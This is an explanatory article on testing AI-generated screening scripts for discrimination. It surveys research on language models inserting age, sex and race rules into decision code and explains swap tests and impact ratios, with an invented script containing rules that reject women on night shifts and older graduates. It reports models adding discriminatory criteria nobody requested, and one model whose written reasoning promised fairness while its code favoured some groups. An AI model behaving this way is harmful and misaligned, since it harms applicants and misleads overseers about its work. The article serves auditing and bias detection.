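# Testing AI-Written Screening Scripts for Discrimination: Swap Tests, Code Scans, Impact Ratios and Version Comparison

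## What is a generated screening script, and what makes one discriminatory?

A screening script is a program that uses records about people to decide who advances, for instance to a job interview, a loan or a benefit payment. Programmers have written such scripts by hand for decades. An AI agent (a language model that can run code and act on the results) can now write one in seconds from a plain English instruction, and the person who gave the instruction may never learn that a program did the screening. The script can contain a rule that rejects people because of their sex, age or ethnicity, even though nobody asked for one. Auditors can look for such rules in several ways, most of them older than language models, but each method misses some discriminatory rules.

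### How a request turns into code

Suppose a manager uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT and types "shortlist these applicants". According to *Using Data Analysis in ChatGPT*, a guide from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), ChatGPT reads the first several rows to learn the column names and the type of data in each, writes Python code to answer the question, runs the code and returns the result. Here, the manager sees a list of names. Using code helps because language models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell or fetching a row, as *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, points out. The agents in that benchmark therefore get a tool that runs Python on the table instead of a copy of the table in their prompt. They inspect the data, try something, and revise the code when the output or an error message calls for it.

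Users can often open the code. OpenAI's help page *Data analysis with ChatGPT* asks them to review the generated code and its assumptions before relying on a result, and warns that the first method chosen may not match what they meant. But OpenAI Academy's *ChatGPT for data analysis* recommends the feature to people without advanced technical skills, who are the least likely to spot a bad line of code.

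The word "shortlist" doesn't specify any criteria, so a model has to infer them, and the column names are the obvious source. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) reproduce this situation in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*. Their prompts list the columns of a German credit dataset, including age, sex, housing and savings, and ask for a self-contained function that returns a yes or no on credit risk. One version of the prompt tells the model to use every column, while another lets it choose the essential ones. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) gives the model a partly written hiring function whose inputs include gender, race and age. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026), Bui, Heilmann and colleagues added fields such as favourite colour and ID number to the lists, and models that were free to choose mostly dropped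 those and kept race, sex and age.

Yang, Shi and colleagues define underspecification in *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, which leaves room for several valid behaviours that contradict one another. Wu's *AssumptionMiner* (2026) similarly defines an implicit assumption in code as a proposition that the prompt does not state but the code behaves as if it were true, where some alternative would satisfy the prompt equally well yet give a different output on at least one permitted input. All 180 programs in Wu's benchmark held at least two such assumptions, with an average of 3.8. Wu deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so these figures do not represent programming in general, and the assumptions mostly concern matters like input checks and error handling. In a screening script, unstated assumptions also determine who counts as suitable.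 A human analyst would probably ask for clarification of a vague request, but a language model tends to pick one reading and continue without mentioning it, according to *ConDABench* (2025).

### Auditing a script and auditing a model's judgement

A language model can also screen applicants itself, without a separate program. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests this arrangement. For each decision, the model is given one applicant's name and profile in a single request, told that it is an automated hiring screener, and asked for a yes or no on an interview and a score from 0 to 100. Researchers can't read the criteria behind such a decision directly, so they have to infer them. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), for example, a model scores synthetic freelancer profiles, and the scores are used as evidence of how much weight it gave each feature.

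A script is much easier to audit than a large model. Its criteria are written in its text, so a reader can point to the offending line. It normally gives the same record the same answer every time, so one run shows what it does with that record. It is also very cheap to run. An auditor can put a million invented applicants through a handful of comparisons on a laptop, whereas a million requests to a large model take substantial money and time. This difference also matters to the organisations that screen applicants. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes industrial systems in which a large model prepares the data and smaller models handle the high-volume ranking, often with a better balance of speed and quality than calling the large model for every pair of applicant and job.

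A script may give different results for the same application if it draws random numbers or reads today's date. It may also call a language model, for example to grade a cover letter, and then part of the decision again depends on a model's output.

If the manager makes the same request next month, the agent may write a new script. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, gave each of 334 prompts to GPT-4-turbo five times. On 84% of the prompts, at least one of the five functions treated people differently by age, but on only 18% did all five do so. For about two thirds of the prompts, the verdict therefore depended on which function was tested. The model is old and its percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the problem of changing drafts remains wherever an agent writes the code afresh.

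Model updates are another source of change. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models on tasks such as trip advice and code explanation, and found that large drops in performance were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left unstated as for those it stated. However, *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that coding models often misread a vague task in the same way each time they write the code. In one case, the task asked for the maximum value in a list of mixed data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept writing code that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest integer.

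A test result therefore applies to only one version of the code. For the result to hold in production, an auditor has to save the tested file and check that the organisation runs that file unaltered on real applicants.

### An example script with six rules

The following example is invented. A company is hiring for its support desk, and its specification (the instruction from which the agent writes the script) reads: "Shortlist applicants with three years' experience and a certificate who can work on site and have a steady work history." The spreadsheet has columns for name, date of birth, gender, postcode, graduation year, years of experience, certificate, longest employment gap in months, and the shift applied for. The agent writes this:

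```python
LOCAL_POSTCODES = {"A1", "A2", "A5", "B3"}

def passes(a):
    if a["years_experience"] < 3:                      # R1
        return False
    if not a["has_certificate"]:                       # R2
        return False
    if a["graduation_year"] < 2000:                    # R3
        return False
    if a["postcode"] not in LOCAL_POSTCODES:           # R4
        return False
    if a["longest_gap_months"] > 12:                   # R5
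        return False
    if a["gender"] == "F" and a["shift"] == "night":   # R6
        return False
    return True

shortlist = [a for a in applicants if passes(a)]
```

The company asked for R1 and R2. R4 and R5 are the agent's readings of two vague phrases. It turned "can work on site" into a fixed list of postcodes, and "a steady work history" into a limit of twelve months on any gap. Both are implicit assumptions in Wu's sense, since other readings were possible. The agent could have proposed asking applicants whether they can commute, or looked at how long they stayed in their last job, and the shortlist would have been different. Nothing in the specification corresponds to R3 or R6. The script never reads the applicant's name or date of birth.

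A model can write an age rule that nobody requested. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a function for Huang and colleagues that favoured candidates between 30 and 50. Their prompt had listed age among the attributes the model could choose to use, much as a spreadsheet of candidates might include an age column.

### Direct use and indirect effect

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, age or ethnicity, that law or policy forbids using as the basis for a decision. Researchers disagree about which characteristics to include. Chen and colleagues include socioeconomic status, while Huang and colleagues include region, education and occupation. Under Huang and colleagues' list, R4 would arguably read a protected attribute directly. Auditors therefore have to start by writing down which attributes they count as protected. For the example script, these are sex, age and ethnicity.

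A script makes direct use of a protected attribute when changing that attribute alone can change the outcome. Write *s* for the script, *x* for all the other fields of a record, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ for two values of the attribute. Huang and colleagues call a function biased if, for some record,

*s*(*x*, *v*₁) ≠ *s*(*x*, *v*₂).

R6 meets this definition. If a woman satisfies the first five rules and applies for the night shift, the script rejects her but passes a man whose record is otherwise the same. R6 does not affect women who apply for the day shift.

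A proxy is a field that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. Through a proxy a script can have an indirect effect. It ignores the attribute, so the two sides of the comparison above are always equal, and yet the groups pass at different rates because their other fields differ:

P(*s* = 1 | *A* = *v*₁) ≠ P(*s* = 1 | *A* = *v*₂),

where *A* is the protected attribute and *s* = 1 means that the script passes the applicant.

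| Rule | Rejects an applicant if | Where the rule came from | Link to a protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | experience is under 3 years | specification | some link to age |
| R2 | there is no certificate | specification | none assumed |
| R3 | graduation year is before 2000 | not asked for | proxy for age |
| R4 | postcode is not on the list | reading of "can work on site" | possible proxy for ethnicity |
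| R5 | longest gap exceeds 12 months | reading of "steady work history" | proxy for sex |
| R6 | a woman applies for nights | not asked for | direct use of sex |

Proxies match protected groups imperfectly. Someone who graduated at 22 in 1999 turns 49 in 2026, so R3 removes most graduates of about that age and above, but a person who took a degree at 45 in 2015 is now 56 and passes. R5 applies to anyone who spent more than a year at home with a child, and more women than men do that. Bui and colleagues give the zip code as their example of a proxy for race. R4's effect depends on who lives inside the listed postcodes and just outside them, which nobody can tell from the code.

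Bui and colleagues also describe a basic principle of the field, fairness through unawareness, under which an algorithm is fair if it does not explicitly use protected attributes. By that standard, the company could make the script fair by deleting the gender column before uploading the spreadsheet, because R6 would then have nothing to read. R3, R4 and R5 would still work as before. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that proxies can sustain discriminatory outcomes even after the sensitive fields are removed.

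However, a link with a protected attribute isn't enough to make a rule discriminatory, or R1 would be discriminatory too. Experience accumulates with age, so a three-year minimum turns away more people of 20 than of 40. R1 differs from R3 in having a reason connected with the job. A support desk may well need people who have done the work before, but it is hard to see how knowing their graduation date would help. R4 and R5 lie somewhere between. The company did want people who can get to the office, but a postcode list is a crude way to find them, and it rejects everyone outside those postcodes who would happily commute or move. Calling either rule discriminatory requires findings about both its effect on the groups and whether the job needs it. Only the effect can be measured, and how good the reason has to be is a legal question.

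### A rejected applicant and four families of tests

A US court case concerned a rule as blunt as R6. In May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup. It alleged that the company itself had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. EEOC (2023) announced a $365,000 settlement and said the company had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied all the allegations, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

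An applicant exposed the rule in a way that would also work on a generated script. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, a woman over 55 applied with her real birth date and was automatically rejected, then applied again with a later birth date and got an interview. The settlement forbids the company to ask for birth dates before a job offer or to screen by age in any other way. The wider ban matters because a rule like R3 can screen by age without a birth date.

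Her second application was in effect a swap test, which runs the script on two records that differ only in a chosen attribute and compares the outputs. A static scan inspects the code without running it, for instance by searching for fields that are protected or could be proxies. Auditors can also run the script on many records and calculate each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the script passes. Dividing that rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio. In differential testing, auditors run several programs written from the same specification on the same inputs and investigate where the outputs differ.

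## How often do language models write protected attributes into decision code?

R3 and R6 are invented, but language models do write rules like them. Since 2023, several research groups have asked models for decision programs and counted how many used a protected attribute. The results range from none to all, depending on the model, the attribute, the wording of the request and the definition of bias. A company therefore cannot rely on any single figure to estimate how likely its own script is to contain such a rule. The studies are more useful for learning which protected attributes models tend to use, and what makes them use these attributes more or less often.

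### Counting biased programs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) took the first measurements in *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation*. According to Huang and colleagues, the study gave a model an unfinished function with a name like `find_disgusting_people` and an input such as ethnicity, had the model complete it, and used another language model to judge whether the result was biased. Huang and colleagues objected that people rarely write such functions and that a language model can misjudge code. They instead used ordinary requests about income, employability and health insurance, and ran the generated functions on inputs that differed in one attribute. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of the functions treated people differently by gender.

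Their main measure is the Code Bias Score,

CBS = *N*<sub>b</sub> / *N*,

where *N*<sub>b</sub> is the number of biased functions and *N* the number of functions the model wrote. Two variants deal with repeated requests. If a model answers each prompt *K* times, CBS_U@*K* is the share of prompts with at least one biased function among the *K*, and CBS_I@*K* is the share for which all *K* are biased. For GPT-4-turbo and age, the ordinary score was 52%, and the two variants with *K* = 5 were the 84% and 18% given in the first section.

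Later researchers changed both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, exclude from *N* any program that fails to run. Chen and colleagues count a function as biased only if changing the attribute alone alters the outcome for more than 10% of the people in a dataset. They chose this threshold themselves and acknowledge that no theory determines what it should be. Bui and colleagues have a language model list the fields that influence each program's result, without running the program, and count it in the numerator if the list includes a sensitive field.

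The same script can be biased under some of these definitions and unbiased under others. Suppose that, because of R6, changing the gender in the record alters the outcome for 6% of the example company's applicants. Huang and colleagues would call the script biased by sex because one such applicant is enough. Bui and colleagues would also call it biased because it reads the gender column, but it would pass Chen and colleagues' threshold.

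Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FairCoder*, abandoned the simple share of biased programs. Their benchmark asks for functions that assess candidates for 540 occupations, applicants for 320 university majors and patients for 95 medical treatments. It gives each model a FairScore between 0 and 1, with higher values being fairer:

FairScore = *R* + *E* − *RE*.

*R* is the share of responses that leave sensitive attributes out, and *E* is an entropy that reaches 1 when all groups receive equal points. A model gets a high FairScore if either number is high. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* uses the same tasks but scores models as (1 − BR) × *E*, where BR, the bias rate, is the share of programs that give different groups different points. A model therefore needs both a low bias rate and a high entropy to score well. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.93 in Du and colleagues'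 study, the best of their 11 models, but only 0.28 in the later study when it wrote code without reasoning first. Most of this gap comes from the formula. The later study's own values for that model (a bias rate of 0.65 and an entropy of 0.75) would give a FairScore of roughly 0.84.

| Study | Models that wrote the code | What counts as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | five models available in 2023 | any change of outcome when one attribute changes |
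| Rabbi and colleagues | four models from 2023 and 2024 | the same, among programs that run |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini | a change of outcome for more than 10% of people |
| Du and colleagues | 11 models, up to GPT-4o | no yes-or-no verdict; a score from 0 to 1 |
| *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* | nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters | different points for different groups in the code |
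| Bui and colleagues | ten models, up to GPT-5 Mini | a sensitive field influences the result |

### Which attributes models use

Rabbi and colleagues used the widest set of tasks, with 343 requests covering social benefits, university places, staff development, health programmes, licences, hobbies and occupations. Each request contains a description of a person that mixes relevant fields with sensitive ones, and a neutrally worded instruction to write a yes-or-no function. For "suitable for journalist", the relevant fields are degree subject and communication skills. One model wrote a function that accepted people with a journalism degree unless they were transgender.

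Each of four models wrote five programs per task. The percentages of programs that Rabbi and colleagues found to be biased were:

| Model | Any of seven attributes | Employment status | Education | Age | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58 | 33.24 | 34.64 | 31.25 | 20.93 | 19.42 |
| codechat-bison | 40.06 | 10.44 | 11.55 | 21.81 | 14.69 | 10.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33 | 22.74 | 17.84 | 14.69 | 5.25 | 4.31 |
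| CodeLlama 70B | 28.34 | 17.49 | 13.94 | 10.50 | 10.90 | 7.81 |

The first column is the main result, but it depends on how many attributes were tested. It includes every program that is biased on at least one of the seven attributes, so a study with three attributes would probably have reported lower figures for the same programs. Rabbi and colleagues single out age and employment status as the worst attributes, but in their own results education is worse than age for three of the four models.

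Other studies also found less bias by race than by most other attributes. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 functions to predict whether a person in the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, earns more than $50,000. They classed 99% of the functions as biased by age, 93% by marital status, 78% by sex and none by race. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, the figures were 82% for age, 74% for sex and 7% for race. Gemini's results were similar. Du and colleagues found less bias by gender and race than by age, income and insurance status, and most of the models they tested favoured university applicants whose parents had a PhD and a high income.

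Developers may have trained their models hardest against the best-known kinds of discrimination. That would explain the results for race, but not the 78% for sex on the Adult data.

The zero for race also leaves out some differences in treatment because of the 10% threshold. Chen and colleagues report a second measure, which is 1 for a person whose outcome stays the same whatever value the attribute takes, and lower for a person whose outcome changes. Its average for race on the Adult data was 0.998, so some functions did treat a few people differently by race.

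The favoured group also differs between models. Among programs that took race into account, GPT-3.5 Turbo's leaned towards Black people, codechat-bison's towards white people, CodeLlama's towards Asian people, and Claude 3 Haiku's towards Hispanic and Asian people. An auditor who only checks whether a script disadvantages the group that usually suffers discrimination could miss a rule that favours that group.

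### Letting the model choose its fields

Much of the bias in these experiments depends on whether the model has to use the sensitive field. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to use every column of the German credit data, 62% of its functions were biased by sex. When it could choose the essential columns itself, the figure fell to 21%. The model seems to have treated sex as nonessential, as it did housing, for which the share of biased functions fell from 83% to 3%. It kept age, however, and the share biased by age rose from 85% to 94%. When a function uses fewer columns, each one has more influence on the result.

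Asking GPT-4o to name the attributes it would want for the task before showing it the actual columns had mixed results. On the Adult data, the share of functions biased by sex fell from 78% to 36%, but on COMPAS, the share biased by race rose from 7% to 80%. Chen and colleagues don't explain this increase, which is larger than most of the improvements in the study.

The kind of program also matters. If the spreadsheet includes past applicants and records who did well, an agent may write a machine-learning pipeline instead of if-statements like those in the example. A pipeline trains a predictive model on old records and uses it to score new ones. Bui and colleagues gave models the same tasks in both forms, with seven datasets and 50 wordings of each request. Sensitive fields influenced the result in 58.7% of cases with if-statements and 88.3% with pipelines, according to the body of the paper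 (the abstract gives 59.2% and 87.7%). For pipelines, the rate ranged from 71.2% with Gemma 3 27B to 98.6% with CodeGemma 7B.

The models were selective about which columns they used. The prompt told them to use only useful attributes, and Llama 3.3 70B kept 89% of the sensitive fields in its pipelines but only 11% of the irrelevant ones, such as a favourite prime number. The models also didn't seem to have trouble recognising the sensitive fields. When Bui and colleagues showed models finished programs and asked whether they used a sensitive attribute, accuracy was about the same for both kinds of program.

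A low rate for if-statements can therefore be misleading. On the income task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B showed no significant use of race in its if-statements, yet 94% of its pipelines included race. The gap widens when there are more columns to choose from. When Bui and colleagues increased the number of non-sensitive fields in a crime dataset from 5 to 90, Llama 3.3 70B's use of sensitive fields fell from 90% to 20% in if-statements, but only from 95% to 93% in pipelines. The drop in if-statements is probably because programmers can write only a limited number of conditions by hand, and the model imitates this. In a pipeline, including another column only requires adding an item to a list.

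The example spreadsheet has nine columns, so it is closer to the short lists. A company with a large personnel database might find fewer rules like R6 among hand-written conditions, but it would have little reason to expect the same of a trained model.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether reasoning reduces bias in generated code. Rabbi and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt: "Let's think step by step. Consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness." GPT-3.5 Turbo's Code Bias Score rose from 60.58% to 72.65%, and codechat-bison's from 40.06% to 55.51%. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the stereotypes a model has learned. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* reports that reasoning lowered the average bias rate of nine models from 0.64 to 0.40.

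The two studies tested almost entirely different models. Only the CodeLlama family appears in both, as a 70-billion-parameter version in one and a 7-billion-parameter version in the other. The figures fell for both versions, from 28.34% to 25.72% for the larger, which was not a significant change, and from 0.78 to 0.21 for the smaller. The prompts also differed. In the second study, ordinary models were told only to think step by step, with no mention of fairness, while models with built-in reasoning used that reasoning instead.

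Part of the second study's improvement may come from how it counted broken programs. A program too broken to contain a complete scoring rule can't contain a biased one, so the bias rate would count it as clean. The study measured code quality with PyLint, a tool that checks Python code for errors and poor style. In the four models whose quality score fell when they reasoned, the average bias rate dropped from 0.68 to 0.21. In the other five, it fell only from 0.61 to 0.56. Llama2-13B, for instance, had one of the largest improvements in bias (0.80 to 0.18), while its quality score fell from 0.80 to 0.27. Rabbi and colleagues would have excluded a broken program if it failed to run. The second study didn't run its programs, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from broken ones.

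Some of the reduction in bias from prompting must be real, though. When the same researchers gave Qwen3-14B a step-by-step prompt designed to remove bias, the bias rate fell from 0.59 to 0.10 and the quality score stayed at 0.84. Chen and colleagues also saw large reductions when they asked GPT-4o to reason about which attributes the task needed and which to avoid. On the Adult data, the share of functions biased by sex fell from 78% to 5%, and the share biased by marital status fell from 93% to 8%. The share biased by age fell only from 99% to 89%.

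Bui and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they scored all their models in the same way and mentioned fairness in the prompt both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In if-statement programs, reasoning reduced the use of sensitive fields in eight of nine models and increased it in the ninth, DeepSeek Coder 33B, from 67.9% to 79.1%. The effect depends on the model, but an increase seems to be the exception. Rabbi and colleagues' warning holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and codechat-bison but is a poor guide to later models.

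Built-in reasoning is probably more relevant to current agents than a prompt that asks for reasoning, but the evidence on it is thin. The second study tested four models with built-in reasoning. When they reasoned, Qwen3-8B became slightly more biased (from 0.60 to 0.64), one model hardly changed, one became modestly less biased, and Qwen3-32B became far less biased but lost much of its code quality.

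An auditor also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning. In one case, a model assessing applicants to a computer teacher programme wrote that it should be cautious about bias and avoid disadvantaging certain groups, but its code then added a point for applicants who were male or belonged to a minority.

### Instructions to be fair

A vague instruction has very little effect. In Bui and colleagues' study, pipelines still used sensitive fields about 90% of the time when the prompt made a general request to avoid biased code. Telling models not to use sensitive attributes, without naming the fields, lowered the average to about two thirds. When the prompt listed the forbidden fields by name, the rate fell from 78.7% to 2.9% for Qwen2.5 72B and from 89.1% to 4.2% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 98.8% to 76.2% for the small CodeGemma 7B. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4o.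 When the prompt named the protected attribute and explained what that meant, none of the functions crossed the study's 10% threshold on any dataset.

Anyone writing a specification can easily name the fields the script must not use, and doing so would probably have prevented R6. But this only covers fields that somebody thought to list, and neither study checked whether the models used proxies instead.

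Feedback from tests also helps. Huang and colleagues reduced GPT-4's overall score from 59.88% to 36.23% with a prompt alone, and to 10.48% when they gave the model their bias test results and asked it to repair the code. Their best combination reached 4.79%.

Agents often divide work among several roles. Rabbi and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference by having copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo act as requirements engineer, architect, developer and tester, each handing its work to the next. The full team scored 24.49%, compared with 35.95% for the developer alone. Most of the benefit seems to come from the requirements engineer, which writes down which factors the program should use before the developer writes code. The score was 20.78% without the tester and 36.97% without both the tester and the requirements engineer.

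Rabbi and colleagues then told every role to consider fairness, and the score rose to 31.06%. They think each agent may have left the problem to the others. However, each arrangement produced only one program per task, and only about 290 of those programs ran. A difference of six or seven points between samples of that size could be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm.

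Model settings can matter as much as wording. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks words. When Rabbi and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.2, CodeLlama 70B's Code Bias Score rose from 28.50% to 65.19%, while codechat-bison's fell from 40.06% to 19.36%. The least biased of the four models at one setting was among the most biased at the other, so a ranking of models by this score means little without the settings.

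### From percentages to real scripts

All of these rates come from prompts that offer the sensitive field to the model, so they estimate how often a model uses such a field when it is available. This may be a common situation. Bui and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act encourages organisations to collect sensitive data to check for bias, so datasets will often include these fields.

The requests are also vaguer than real specifications tend to be. The example company listed four criteria, but most prompts in these studies name a goal and leave the criteria to the model. The requirements engineer's success suggests that clear criteria reduce the rate, though Rabbi and colleagues tested this with only one model.

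Some of the highest figures come from code that makes predictions rather than decisions about who gets something. The 78% for sex on the Adult data comes from functions that estimate income. Men and women differ in average income, so using sex can make the estimate more accurate. Nobody loses a job or a loan unless someone uses the estimate to decide about them. The hiring tasks in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* are closer to the example. Averaged over gender, race and age, the bias rate for hiring was 0.42 without reasoning and 0.25 with it, well below the 0.81 and 0.54 for medical treatment.

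The results also depend on which attributes are counted as sensitive. Rabbi and colleagues include education and employment status, which many employers and benefit offices legitimately consider. Their own lists of relevant fields include education for occupations, employee status for social benefits and age for licences. A program that reserves unemployment benefit for unemployed people rightly treats people differently by employment status. Readers who care about sex, age and ethnicity will learn more from the columns for those attributes than from the overall score.

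A program can use a protected field without harming a group. Bui and colleagues describe their measure as one of risk, because a trained model that receives sex as an input can make biased predictions or not, depending on its data. Sensitive fields also have legitimate uses, such as correcting for bias during training, but when Bui and colleagues checked 180 pipelines by hand, all of them used the fields only to predict. The link to harm is more direct in if-statement programs, but the score is the same whether a rule affects many applicants or almost none. A program that gives extra points to a disadvantaged group also counts as biased.

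In another respect, the figures are too low. Rabbi and colleagues, Bui and colleagues and the reasoning study all state that their measures can miss discrimination through proxies. None of them would flag R5 or R3, because neither the length of an employment gap nor the criterion in R3 is on any list of sensitive attributes. Of the six rules, the measures would flag only R6 and perhaps R4, which might count under the definitions that include region.

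Results don't transfer well between benchmarks, either, so finding little bias in an agent's code on one set of tasks is weak evidence about how it will do on a new one. ProbeDebias, a tool introduced in the reasoning study, detects biased reasoning and rewrites it before the model writes the code. It cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's bias rate from 0.58 to 0.09 on the FairCoder tasks, but on 32 tasks from an earlier version of Rabbi and colleagues' benchmark, the share of biased programs fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%.

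The models tested are old by 2026 standards. Rabbi and colleagues published in 2026, but the newest model they tested is a version of Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o, also from 2024. The newest named model whose code appears in any of the six studies is GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, and Bui and colleagues left it out of their tests of prompts to save computing costs. Newer models might follow fairness instructions better, as the larger models did in Bui and colleagues' study. They might also write pipelines more readily, which would raise the rate, and the existing percentages don't show which effect is larger.

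The studies also test a narrower task than an agent performs. Their prompts describe the fields and ask for a function, rather than giving the model a spreadsheet of real applicants to inspect and filter. An agent working from such a spreadsheet sees actual names and dates of birth, and may revise its script after looking at the first shortlist.

An agent may also invent applicants to test its script on, and these can reflect stereotypes too. Du and colleagues asked 11 models to write both functions and test cases, and nine had a lower FairScore on the test cases than on the functions. When asked for a high-risk HIV case, the models frequently made the patient a Black man. If an agent invents strong candidates in the same way, its test may cover only people who fit the model's stereotype of a strong candidate.

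## How does a swap test work on a script?

Huang and colleagues, Rabbi and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all counted biased programs by running swap tests, and an auditor can run the same test on a single script. The test is easy to run, and most of the difficulty is in finding records that would reveal a biased rule.

### A test without an answer key

Software testers usually run a program on inputs for which they already know the right output. A way of telling whether an output is right is called a test oracle. Screening scripts often lack one, because nobody can say for certain whether a particular applicant belongs on the shortlist, and two experienced recruiters might disagree.

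Metamorphic testing, the subject of a survey by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, gets round this problem. Instead of checking one output, the tester checks a rule about how the outputs of related inputs must compare, known as a metamorphic relation. If the outputs break the rule, the program has a fault, even if the tester can't tell which output is wrong. For a swap test, the relation is

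*s*(*x*, *a*) = *s*(*x*, *a*′),

where *s* and *x* are again the script and all the other fields, and *a* and *a*′ are any two values of the protected attribute. If the script rejects a woman and passes a man whose record is otherwise the same, it has broken the relation, whether or not either of them deserves an interview.

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) describe Themis, an automatic tool they built on this idea. They point out that comparing the two results serves as the oracle, the check that decides whether a test passes, so a computer can generate and check tests without human help. They also treat each test as a small experiment. Only one thing differs between the two runs, so it must have caused any difference in the result.

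But a script can satisfy the relation without being fair or even sensible. A script that rejects everybody satisfies it, and so does one that picks people by favourite colour.

### The procedure

An auditor needs the saved script, a set of base records and a list of values for the attribute. The test then takes a few lines of Python:

```python
def swap_test(records, field, values):
    flips = []
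    for r in records:
        outcomes = {v: passes({**r, field: v}) for v in values}
        if len(set(outcomes.values())) > 1:
            flips.append((r, outcomes))
    return len(flips) / len(records), flips
```

The expression `{**r, field: v}` copies a record and changes one field. The test makes one copy of each base record for every value, runs the script on all the copies, and counts a flip if they don't all get the same answer. It returns the flips and the flip rate, which is the number of records that flipped divided by the number of base records. Galhotra and colleagues call this rate the causal discrimination score when they calculate it over all possible inputs.

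On the example script, swapping gender exposes R6. R3 turns away most older graduates, but swapping the date of birth produces no flips because the script reads only the graduation year. To catch R3, the auditor has to decide which other fields should change along with the date of birth.

*Bias Unveiled* (Ling, Rabbi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test generator called Solar, which reads a definition of the task and writes both the prompt for the model and the test cases. For the journalist task, Solar creates people who are identical in every field, including degree and communication skills, except gender. It then calls the generated function on each of them and reports a failure if the results differ. This catches the function that accepted journalism graduates unless they were transgender, but only when the people in the test have journalism degrees. The task also allows a degree in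 communication, but the function rejects everyone with that degree, so a test using those people finds no difference by gender.

Chen and colleagues start with real data and group continuous fields into categories. Ages in the Adult data, for example, become six bands, from 17–25 to 66 and over. Their algorithm then copies each person's record once for every value of the protected attribute and puts the copies into separate datasets. If the attribute is sex, everyone is male in one dataset and female in another. They run the function on the original data and each variant, then compare the answers person by person.

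They also treated each of the nine columns of the German credit data as protected, one at a time. An auditor could do the same with the example script by swapping graduation years, postcodes and employment gaps separately. All three swaps would produce flips. These would show the auditor which fields to investigate, but wouldn't prove that R3, R4 or R5 discriminates.

The last step is to trace each flip to a line of code. The auditor runs both versions of the record with a tool that logs each line as it executes, and looks for where the logs diverge. For R6, both versions get through the first five rules, and then the woman's run ends with a rejection. In a script that awards points, the cause may come earlier. If one line deducts a point from women and a later line rejects anyone with fewer than five points, the logs diverge at the later line even though the deduction caused the flip, so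 the auditor should also compare the values of the variables.

### How many flips are too many?

Rabbi and colleagues tolerate no flips, while Chen and colleagues allow up to 10%. Chen and colleagues based their threshold on the four-fifths rule, a guideline for US employers under which a selection rate below 80% of the reference group's may indicate discrimination. They think the rule implies an upper limit of 20% on changed outcomes, but that changes affecting only a few per cent of people are often noise, so they chose 10% as a point in between.

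An auditor shouldn't copy this threshold. Under it, a rule that rejects 9% of people because of their sex would count as unbiased. That would be about 2,400 of the 26,904 people in the Adult data after duplicates are removed. The argument about noise doesn't apply either, because Chen and colleagues' prompt asked for deterministic functions. If such a function treats a woman differently from an otherwise identical man, it will do so every time because of how it is coded.

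The analogy with the four-fifths rule is also weak. That rule compares two selection rates, whereas the flip rate is a share of everyone tested. A script might pass 5% of applicants if they were all men and none if they were all women. Its flip rate would be 5%, so it would count as unbiased even though it rejects every woman. The more selective a script is, the more it can discriminate while staying under the threshold.

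A threshold makes some sense for Chen and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare prompts across hundreds of functions and separate rules with broad effects from rules that rarely matter. But the threshold also affected their other experiments. They showed GPT-4o some functions that had passed the test as examples of unbiased code, and two of the three examples for each attribute still took that attribute as an input. They intended the attribute to have too little influence to change the outcome, but passing the test means only that it changes no more than 10% of outcomes.

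The natural threshold for an audit is zero, so any flip deserves an explanation. Some flips will have a good one, as when a benefit is meant only for unemployed people. The flip rate helps show how many people a rule affects, especially when compared with the size of the shortlist. If 2% of applicants reach the shortlist and changing the recorded sex would alter the outcome for 0.2% of applicants, there is one affected applicant for every ten on the list.

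### Random records and the rule of three

The simplest way to choose base records is to draw them at random, either from past applicants or from a generator that invents them. Themis invents them from a schema that describes the valid values of each field. The user supplies the schema and the program, and Themis draws inputs from the schema with equal probability.

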